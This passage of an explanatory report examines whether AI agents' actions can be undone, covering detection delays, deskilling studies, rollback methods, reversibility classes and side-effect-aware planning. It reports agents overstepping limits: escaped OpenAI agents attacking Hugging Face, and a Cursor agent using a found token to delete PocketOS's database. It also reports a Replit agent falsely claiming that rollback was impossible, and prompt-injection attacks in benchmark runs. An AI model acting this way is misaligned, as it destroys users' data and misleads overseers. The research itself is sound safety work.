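where the terms on the left are the time they take to notice the change, to decide what to do and to carry out the repair, and $T_{\text{window}}$ is how long correction remains possible. A reversibility check estimates only the repair time, and only for the agent.

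Suppose the clinic's staff can restore its backup in two days, which gives them a score of 0.81. If a nurse first notices missing allergy notes after 20 days, recovery takes 22 days and the score falls to 0.10. If the clinic overwrites its backups every two weeks, the backup they need is already gone, and the staff must spend 40 days retyping on top of the 20 they have lost, for a score of about 0.002. The agent still scores 0.90 because the check runs at the moment of the move and assumes that the agent could start converting the records back immediately.

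In the Medicare case, nearly all the delay came before Services Australia knew about the breach. Its security team confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 passed before it emailed the agency. The agency took the remaining five days to read the email and investigate.

People can also be slow to notice a problem because they see a warning sign but don't immediately realize that it matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents had worked together on a message board and that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot this. An internal team had observed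 an agent using a message board in late May.

These two incidents show that detection can take weeks or months at a leading AI company, even when the company runs the agents itself. They became public because they went badly, so we can't tell from them how long detection usually takes.

The time available for correction may also be getting shorter. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop ways of exploiting a weakness within hours. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports another government advisory's warning that the time between discovering a weakness and using it in attacks is shrinking from days to hours. These are official warnings rather than measurements, but if they are right, an agency that checks its inbox once a day and then needs several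 days to confirm a weakness could easily act too late.

#### When an agent works faster than people can check

Bansal and colleagues point out that users find it much harder to follow and interrupt an agent that takes hundreds of steps, runs several at once or finishes each in a fraction of a second. They compare this with high-speed trading, where a program may place many orders.

Suppose the clinic's agent tidies 600 patient records an hour, and a receptionist needs two minutes to check each one. She needs 20 hours to check one hour of the agent's work, so if both keep working, her backlog grows by 19 hours of checking every hour. The agent can reverse any single edit in a second, so every edit passes the reversibility check.

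Meanwhile, other people act on the edited records. If a pharmacist fills a prescription from a record with the wrong dose, restoring the record doesn't bring the medicine back. The edit was reversible when the agent made it, but after a few hours neither the staff nor the agent can undo its effects.

The clinic could limit the agent to 30 edits an hour, which is as many as the receptionist can check. It could also hold each edit for a day before applying it. Either rule would give up some of the speed the clinic wanted from the agent, and a one-day hold would be dangerous if the edit recorded a newly discovered allergy.

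### Skill

Staff who notice a mistake in time still have to know how to correct it. If an agent has done the work for years, they may have forgotten how, and newer colleagues may never have learned. In their survey of earlier work, Klassen and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's warning that human "know-how erodes" as people delegate more functions to machines.

#### The colonoscopy study

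The best-known evidence from experienced professionals concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video while the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI.

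The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

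The result is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomized. All four centres introduced the tool at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Workload may have been a factor, because busier doctors may search less carefully, and the study covers 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

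The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the 28.4 percent before it was introduced. If the tool helps doctors find adenomas, as it has in many randomized trials, a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain why the assisted rate was lower too. A change in patients or workload could explain both lower rates.

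Even if the tool did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without the tool because they had got used to its prompts. Their attention might return within days if the tool were removed for good, but they would need retraining to regain a lost skill. The study can't show which happened, because the doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it.

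#### Experiments with students and programmers

Randomized experiments avoid many of these problems, though they mostly involve people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports one with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints written with the help of teachers, and some with no AI. The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the group without AI during practice, but 17 percent worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. The students given hints did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

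*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar gap among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50 percent on a later quiz without it, compared with 67 percent for those who worked alone. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code.

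Both experiments measured results soon after practice, so they don't show what happens after years of working with AI. But they show that people can complete a task well with AI and then be less able to do it without, which matters for a clinic where half the staff joined after the agent did. The weakness in finding errors is especially concerning because people often have to find a mistake before they can undo it. Results also depended heavily on how people used the AI, so a clinic might keep more of its skill by having staff do part of the work themselves.

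If a clinic hands its billing to an agent for two years, the agent can return every file and password on request, so the handover passes a reversibility check. But the staff will have missed two years of billing practice, which the agent can't restore.

### Many small handovers

A clinic that can no longer do its own billing can hire someone who can. Hiring becomes harder if every other clinic has also handed its billing to an agent and nobody trains for the job. Each handover may have been easy to reverse when it happened.

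The stepwise inaction baseline can miss such a loss because it measures each action separately. Suppose each new handover cuts a society's remaining chance of managing without AI by 5 percent. Each cut looks small, but after 20 handovers only 36 percent of the original chance is left.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way even if no AI tries to seize power. Its premise is that large institutions serve people's interests partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because the institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This need gives people influence even where they have few formal rights. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a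 reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

If AI can do more of this work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Competition pushes them to switch, since a company that keeps human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. People who earn less have less money to spend on political campaigns, and governments that rely on taxes from AI companies have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters. Eventually people may be unable to regain their influence, because their work, money and votes will no longer count for much.

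The main reply is that people would keep control if AI systems reliably did what their users and owners wanted. The systems could warn people about the trend, help them organize, and carry out the policies they chose. Voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds, or require human officials in important posts. On this view, the handovers are no more dangerous than earlier waves of automation, and the remaining danger is that a few people end up controlling most of the AI.

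Kulveit and colleagues don't think obedient AI would be enough. An AI that faithfully serves a company will help it replace its staff, and one that faithfully serves a government will help it manage without its citizens' cooperation. Each system does what its owner wants, but together they produce a result most people would reject. People would have to agree on limits while institutions still needed their work and cooperation.

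The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would coordinate in time. Societies have sometimes done so, for example when they limited working hours or banned child labour, even though any company that ignored the rules would gain an advantage. But workers at that time could stop the factories by striking. A strike has much less force if AI can run the factories. No one has tested the argument as a whole, and it depends on AI becoming able to replace people in nearly every role. People keep some bargaining power where AI still needs human partners.

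Warnings from AI advisers would help only if people were willing to pay to follow the advice. An adviser could recommend that the clinic's staff do the billing by hand one week a month. The clinic would have to pay for that practice every month, while a competitor that skipped it could charge patients less.

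## Undoing the actions of software agents

A computer can copy a file or database exactly before an agent changes it, which should make an agent's mistakes easier to undo in software than anywhere else. But the agent's actions often affect people and systems that the copy doesn't cover, and the people who need the copy may not have access to it.

### Rollback, compensation and external effects

A rollback restores a system to a saved earlier state. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this for agents working on long engineering tasks. Each time the agent makes a decision, the program saves the agent's working folder and its record of the task so far. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier save. The program then restores deleted files, removes new ones and reverses edits, and the agent tries again with a note about what went wrong. Agents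 that could rewind completed more tasks than agents that carried on from the mistake or started over.

The program can't undo external effects, which are changes outside that folder, such as a request sent to another company's service. If the agent has emailed a customer, restoring the folder may remove the draft, but the email stays in the customer's inbox.

Compensation is an action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the exact earlier state, such as sending a correction or cancelling a ticket for a fee. Database designers have used it since the 1980s in "sagas", long transactions in which each step is paired with another that offsets it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to agents whose users change their instructions partway through a task. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and has no exact inverse,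 then goes back to just before it.

Suppose an agent planning a trip spends five steps reading about trains and museums, books a hotel at step six and then looks for restaurants nearby. The user then says she is bringing her dog, which the hotel doesn't allow. The agent cancels the hotel, keeps the first five steps and plans again from the sixth. In tests with simulated tools, this approach worked about as well as starting over and discarded about a fifteenth as many finished steps.

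Zhai and colleagues write that a better planner "cannot unsend an email". Similarly, the user still has to pay a cancellation fee, however good the agent is.

Rollback can cause new harm. After a restore, an agent may write a slightly different request for a payment it has already made, and the bank will treat it as a second payment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk in a survey of research on agents that carry memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 of the 435 works it classifies offer any form of rollback, even though many of the survey's searches targeted rollback and related topics. Those 27 include works that only reset the agent's own memory or compensate for a half-finished task. Ding and colleagues think undoing an effect in the outside world is rarer still. They found no work that reported how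 often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had gone wrong, or what resources it required. Their counts cover only the works they collected, not the whole field.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi proposed a way to rate actions before an agent takes them. It puts each call to a software tool into one of five classes, based on what a particular party, the "principal", could restore or make up for afterwards.

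| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a result the principal accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
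| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the result | Never act without explicit permission |

Restoring the earlier state exactly requires that someone saved it in full, that the principal can already write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log that records every change to a database may meet only the first of these conditions.

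An operator can lower a call to R1 by having the system save the current state first. The system must confirm the save before the agent acts. If the save fails, the stricter class applies again. Saving a copy never lowers the class of a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. They rated 115 of the other 203 irreversible and 31 restorable. A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it, and any call the system doesn't recognize counts as R4.

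### One action, different classes

Suppose a car rental firm's agent cancels the wrong booking. The firm has saved the old booking and the agent is allowed to restore it, so the cancellation is R1 for the firm. Under the suggested rule, the agent may act first and report afterwards.

The customer can't write to the firm's database and has to find someone at the firm who can, so the same cancellation is R3 for her. If she first learns of it at the airport desk, after the last car has gone, she may miss the wedding she was driving to. The cancellation is then R4 for her, even though the firm can still restore the database entry in a second.

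The choice of principal also affects what counts as compensation. R2 requires a result that the principal accepts. If the principal is the firm, a refund may be enough, even if the customer still misses the wedding.

The classes can also be too strict. The leave request that only the employee could withdraw would be R3, the same class as a six-month dispute with a bank. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 covers several different situations.

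A designer could rate each action separately for everyone it affects and apply the strictest rating. The agent would then have to ask before cancelling a booking, but also before making almost any other change to a customer's booking.

If the firm's system automatically emails the customer about the cancellation, an outsider has seen the change, so the third condition for R1 fails. But under the current convention, an incidental notification doesn't raise the class. The rating then depends on whether the firm can restore the booking, regardless of what the customer has done since reading the email.

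Judgments about who sees a change and who can reverse it seem to matter a great deal in practice. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the draft ratings for 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Of the 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, only one kept that rating. A review by one coauthor with AI suggestions can't settle which ratings are right, but with so few confirmed, the draft's restorable label is a weak basis for letting an agent act first and notify people later.

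### Restoring a file can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some claimed ways of undoing an action work. In one test, their program saved a text file and then changed it as an agent would. In some cases, a colleague's legitimate edit followed. They then tried three methods of undoing the agent's edit. Each cell in the table covers four versions of the file, which differed only in their characters and line endings.

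| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Original restored | Colleague's work erased | Colleague's work erased |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Original restored | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Original restored | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept | Stops and leaves the file alone |

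A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to distinguish the agent's changes from the colleague's. It kept the colleague's work in all four cases where the edits were separate. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. Each time, the file matched its earlier state exactly, so a reversibility check that compares the file only with its starting state would count the rollback as a complete success.

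The same thing could happen to the clinic. If the staff notice a problem 20 days after the move and restore their backup, they get the old system back but lose the test results they entered in those 20 days. The longer people take to notice a mistake, the more of their own work a full rollback is likely to destroy.

#### Version histories and databases

The next tests used Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 scenarios with six tools, each with two sample texts, and got the same result for both texts every time.

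The undo command worked on an ordinary saved version in Git. When the agent had saved a version partway through merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the markers of the unfinished merge. When a colleague had since saved a newer version, the command undid the wrong one. It stepped back by one version, which removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

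In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its earlier state. If someone had added a row to the table in the meantime, the database still returned to that state, but the row was lost.

SQLite also has a ROLLBACK command, which cancels changes that the database has not yet made final. It could not undo the agent's changes, because the agent's tool made each one final before reporting back. A more careful method worked, in which the program saved the old value and restored it only if the entry still held what the agent had written. If someone had since changed the entry, the program kept the newer value.

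#### Unsaved drafts in a browser

Most browsers can reopen a closed tab, but they may not restore the text typed into it. In the versions tested, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari restored only an empty box. All three lost text typed into an unsaved rich-text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics. When the page itself saved every keystroke on the computer, the text came back in all three.

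Chromium and Firefox recovered the saved text after a restart with the same user profile, but not with a separate profile. A colleague trying to recover the draft from her own computer would have much the same problem: she couldn't reach it, even though it still existed.

### How often an agent would have to ask

A rating system is only practical if it doesn't interrupt people constantly. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often theirs would interrupt people by working out where it would have paused to ask for approval in 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. The agents in these runs all used the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their tasks included banking, travel and customer service.

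In 949 of these runs, the benchmark's designers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of those to a particular action. Their system would have paused before all 29 actions, while a rule of asking before every change would have caught 18 of them.

The whole difference comes from how the two methods treat fetching a web page. The rating system treats a web request as a possible leak once an agent has read data, because the request can carry information out. If web requests count as ordinary reading, the system also catches only 18.

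The system's better ratings would not have reduced interruptions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. Of the 770 runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving files in advance removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because very few of the agents' actions were private file edits that a saved copy could fully restore.

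Waghmare and Sufi say their results don't establish that the ratings are accurate across all 536 tools, that recovery is reliable in general, or that the system would reduce harm in real use. They chose the recovery tests to check particular claims, and none of the tests had two parties editing at once. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused a request, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

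### Deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes business management software for car rental firms. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the agent as one from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described 30 hours of chaos.

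The database was on servers run by a hosting company, Railway. According to Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume, the unit of storage that held the database. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have from a person. Crane wrote that the volume's backups were stored inside it, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

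More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It then restored the data from a snapshot it held. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* adds that Railway has since extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

The deletion would fall into different classes for different parties. Railway had a copy of the data and could restore it. PocketOS could restore only old data by itself and had to wait for Railway, so for PocketOS the deletion is R3 at best. The car rental firms could not restore anything. They pieced their bookings together from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Particle News' *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*. Restoring the data did not recover the time they had lost or help any customer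 who had already left without a car.

A reversibility check should have blocked this deletion, since the agent could not restore the volume, but the check would have needed correct information about what the volume contained. According to Particle News, Crane published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not checked which environments the volume belonged to. A check that relied on the agent's guess could have approved the deletion as harmless.

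Another Railway customer later asked for the same kind of rescue in a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because this customer had lost the data through a command inside the database, while the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume through Railway's own interface. Both customers needed Railway's help to recover a live database, but the safeguard that saved PocketOS's data was designed only for volumes deleted through that interface.

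An agent can also be wrong about whether a change can be undone. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that an agent made by the software company Replit had deleted his live database and told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Someone who believed the agent might have given up or started rebuilding the database.

An agent's report that it has destroyed data can also be largely right. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy. It reported that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame, and backups recovered only part of the data. The people affected can't tell from the agent's message alone whether such a report is right, so they need someone who can look at the backups.

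### Choosing a remedy

When nobody can restore the earlier state, someone has to choose between imperfect remedies. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied which remedies people prefer. They asked 20 people to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. The researchers used the answers to identify eight qualities of a good plan, including speed, likely success, avoiding new harm, communication and respect for the user's choices.

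Another 230 people compared pairs of plans, making 1,130 judgments in total. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs, even when these were somewhat less thorough or did less to prevent the same harm from happening again. Communication and the user's choices mattered more in scenarios about mental health support or access to accounts.

Li and colleagues used these judgments to train a small model that predicts which plan people would prefer. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to clean up harm on a simulated desktop computer. In one task, an agent has shared a file of confidential staff information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who can open the file and shares it again in the right channel. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed ten plans, the trained model picked one, and the agent carried it out.

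Human judges rated the results on the Elo scale. Agents using the trained model scored 120 points higher than agents with no help in choosing a plan, which means judges would prefer their results about 67 percent of the time. They scored 45 points higher than agents for which another AI model had picked the plan using a written list of the eight qualities, which means judges would prefer their results about 56 percent of the time. The smaller lead is uncertain because an AI judge comparing the same results put the agents with the written list first, and Li and colleagues say the difference is within the margin of error.

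A higher score means that people liked the clean-up better, not that it restored the earlier state. Colleagues who read the staff information still know it after the agent deletes the message. The study also assumes that someone has already detected the harm and that the agent makes the repair, so BackBench can't show whether the people affected could manage without the agent. Li and colleagues told the agents not to email the user or anyone else involved, which limited how well the agents could keep people informed.

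The raters disagreed a lot about which plans were better. Two people rated the same pair of plans in 130 cases, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If raters choose each plan half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.15 means they agreed in about 57.5 percent of cases.

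Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. Careless ratings, or pairs of plans of nearly equal quality, could also have lowered the figure. The trained model's clear lead over the unaided agent suggests that the ratings contain some shared preferences. But all the raters were in the United States, had a degree and reported having programming skills, so a rental firm's desk staff might judge a technical recovery plan differently.

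Because the raters agreed so little, a remedy that suits most of them could easily be wrong for the person who was harmed. The agent could ask that person first, but waiting for an answer would slow the remedy, and the raters valued speed.

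## Scoring a plan by what others can still do afterwards

Before an agent acts, it can compare several ways of doing its task and choose the one that leaves other people best able to do theirs. The simplest way to build such an agent is to keep the side-effect penalty but compute it from other people's abilities instead of the agent's.

### Goals and plans that an agent blocks

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) scores a plan by what others can still do afterwards. It uses symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A state is a list of facts, such as where a screwdriver is. Each action requires some facts to be true and changes others. Several agents share the world, and each has its own set of actions. The acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then one of the agents gets a turn.

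A goal is achievable by agent $i$ in a given state if some sequence of agent $i$'s own actions leads from that state to the goal. A plan has a goal side effect on agent $i$ if the agent could achieve some goal before the plan but not after it. To score a plan, a designer lists pairs of goals and agents, $H$, and adds up the weights $w$ of the pairs that the plan $\pi$ makes unachievable:

$$\text{goal score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,G \text{ is unachievable by agent } i \text{ after } \pi\,\big]$$

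The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A goal's weight can be the probability that someone will want the goal, or how important the goal is even if nobody is likely to pursue it.

The goal score can miss harm to people because a goal counts as achievable if any sequence of actions reaches it, however long or obscure. The clinic's staff can get their old records system back by spending 40 days retyping everything, so the agent's move counts as having no goal side effect on them. Klassen and colleagues mention that a designer could also count a loss when a goal becomes harder to achieve.

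They also define a policy side effect, which occurs when a policy that used to reach a goal no longer does. If the staff's policy is to restore last night's backup and the agent deletes the backup, the plan has a policy side effect, even though they could still retype the data. Blocking a goal also blocks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can block a policy and leave the goal achievable.

The main example is a robot truck that crosses a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil cuts the animals off from all three, so the goal score is 3 when every weight is 1.

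The truck can also clean up to three squares. In a better plan, it takes another route and cleans some of the squares behind it. The beaver can then reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, so only the wood is lost and the goal score is 1. The policy score is 2, because the beaver can no longer use its path to the wood and the raccoon can no longer use its planned path to the fountain. If the raccoon knows only that path, it is no better off than if the truck had cut it off from the fountain completely.

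### Finding a plan that blocks less

Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by turning the original problem into a larger one that an ordinary planning program can solve. For the goal score, the larger problem works as follows:

1. The acting agent reaches its own goal.
2. A bookkeeping action saves a copy of the state at that moment.
3. For each pair on the list, the program tries to reach the other agent's goal using only that agent's actions.
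4. If it succeeds, it ticks off the pair for free. Otherwise it ticks off the pair and pays the pair's weight.
5. It restores the saved state and moves on to the next pair.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that the optimal solution to the larger problem contains a plan with the lowest possible goal score. The method for policies is similar but doesn't have to search for new plans. It works backwards from each goal through the other agent's plan to find which facts must be true for the remaining steps to succeed, then checks whether those facts still hold.

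They tested these methods on the truck and on puzzles adapted from planning competitions. In the puzzles, aircraft carry passengers, hoists store crates, or robots paint floor tiles that nobody can stand on afterwards. They compared the results with those from ordinary planning and from a method that changes as few facts as possible. The table totals their results for ten problems and omits two that repeat a storage problem with extra objects.

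| What the planner minimized | Other agents' plans blocked (of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its own task | 40 | 6 |
| Changes to the world | 33 | 4 |
| Blocked plans | 11 | Not reported |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | 1 |

Ordinary planning blocked about three quarters of the other agents' plans but less than a quarter of their goals. Those agents could usually still get what they wanted if they found a new way to do it. Finding a new way is easy for a planning program but can be hard for a person who has always done a job one way.

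Changing as little as possible was a poor substitute for considering the other agents. In one floor-painting problem, it cut unrequested changes from six to two but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable.

Klassen and colleagues warn against generalizing from these counts, which depend heavily on the puzzles. They chose puzzles in which agents can easily get in each other's way, and each problem lists only a few goals. Planning to protect goals is also slow, taking between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. In one storage problem, adding two useless copies of every object raised the setup time alone from about one second to about 50.

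The score covers only what the other agents can do immediately after the plan, and only the goals on the list. Klassen and colleagues note that an agent might disrupt unlisted goals to protect the listed ones.

### A reward for leaving others well placed

A symbolic planner needs a full description of what every action does. In reinforcement learning an agent can learn this by trial and error, and Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, adapted the idea to that setting. *Epistemic Side Effects* later extended their reward to cover what people have seen. In the original, the agent receives only its usual reward $r_1$, weighted by $\alpha_1$, until its last step. If it finishes in state $s'$, it then receives

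$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here each possible value function $V$ depends only on the state of the world and has probability $P(V)$. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ caring coefficients. If $\alpha_2$ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

Each value function can describe what a person would really do, even if their approach is slow or roundabout, so it doesn't have to be optimal. Relative reachability, by contrast, assumes that the actor always finds the best policy.

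The earlier reward for future tasks is a special case of this one. Its extra term is scaled by the probability that the current task has ended, which is 1 once the agent has finished and $1-\gamma$ before that. With no discounting, γ is 1, so the extra term is zero until the last step. The agent then receives

$$r_1(s,a,s') + \beta \sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s')$$

on that step. This is the caring reward with $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = \beta$ and each $V_i^*$ given probability $F(i)$. But every $V_i^*$ measures how well the acting agent itself could do task $i$. The future-task reward is therefore what remains of the caring reward if the only person who will ever use the kitchen again is the robot.

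The match is exact only without discounting and for the simplest version of the future-task reward. The version with a reference agent that does nothing also has a counterpart, which caps the reward for each $V$ at the value of $V$ in the starting state. These two agree if the world is deterministic and the starting state serves as the reference.

### The kitchen experiment

Alamdari and colleagues used a simulated kitchen to test whether the difference matters. One agent prepares food and leaves, and another comes in to do its own task. Each loses a point for every action. The researchers compared three rewards. The first covered only the first agent's own task. The second added the value of the next task as if the first agent were going to do it, following Krakovna and colleagues. The third instead added the value of the next task for the agent that would actually do it, with both caring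 coefficients set to 1.

Each cell below lists the extra steps for the acting agent, then the extra steps for the next agent. A negative number means the next agent saved steps.

| Acting agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, 0 |
| Adds the next task as if it would do it itself | 1, 0 | 1, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
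| Adds the next task as the next agent would do it | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, an agent that cares only about its own task leaves the fridge open and spoils the remaining ingredients, even though closing it takes one step. The agent and the next cook have the same abilities, so an agent that imagines coming back to cook does just as well as one that considers the next cook.

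In the peanut test, the acting agent contaminates the kitchen. Someone without allergies can cook there after one step of cleaning, but someone with an allergy needs it disinfected, which takes two steps. The acting agent has no allergy, so if it prepares the kitchen for its own return, it cleans and leaves, and the next agent, who has an allergy, can't cook there.

In the salt test, the next agent needs the salt shaker back on the shelves. If the tall acting agent expects to be the next user, it may put the shaker on the top shelf, where the shorter agent is slower to reach it. Returning the salt takes the tall agent one extra step whichever shelf it uses, so it could have avoided the harm without taking any more steps, but its reward gave it no reason to.

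The cookie test shows that the reward can also lead an agent to help the next one. The next agent needs a hot oven, so the first agent turns it on before leaving. This saves the next agent two steps, but leaving the oven on would be a hazard if nobody came. Capping the reward at its starting value removes the first agent's reason to turn the oven on.

The peanut and salt tests are direct evidence that an agent can preserve its own options and still leave someone else worse off. They don't show how often this happens, because Alamdari and colleagues designed each case to illustrate one point and told the acting agent exactly what the next agent wanted. A workshop version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), adds that no action had a random outcome.

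In another test, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and each enters by a different door. An agent that planned for its own return left the doll at its own door. An agent with the caring reward left the doll as close as possible to most of the others.

### Sharing a key

A person may be able to do a job but lack access to something they need for it. Alamdari and colleagues modelled this with a locked mail room whose key can hang in three places. Five other agents may want to collect a package, and each can enter only some rooms. The acting agent's reward depends on the share of them who could get the key, weighted by $\alpha_2$. With $\alpha_2$ at 1, the acting agent left the key in the nearest place, which only two of the five could enter. At 5 it chose a room open to four, and at 25 it walked to the common area, which everyone could enter. The acting agent can enter all three places,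 so a test of its own access would score them the same.

The caring coefficient here sets how many steps the agent will take for the sake of other people. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, using a world where two agents work at the same time. Each has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there and leave. The second agent follows fixed rules and waits near the exit if the key is missing. The first agent learns how to act while receiving a share $\alpha_2$ of the second agent's reward at every step.

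| Caring coefficient $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. If the first agent also lets the second go first, it loses another eight points and saves the second agent eight, so this is worthwhile only when it values the second agent's points above its own. Giving the second agent's points a very small weight is therefore enough to prevent nearly all the harm.

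But the size of this effect depends on how the designers scored failure. The second agent's −123 includes a penalty of 100 for never making its box. If the penalty were 10, it would get −33 whether or not the first agent returned the key. With $\alpha_2$ at 1, the first agent would then keep the key and save itself a point, even though the second would still be unable to do its job. Alamdari and colleagues recognize the wider problem that agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and say suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

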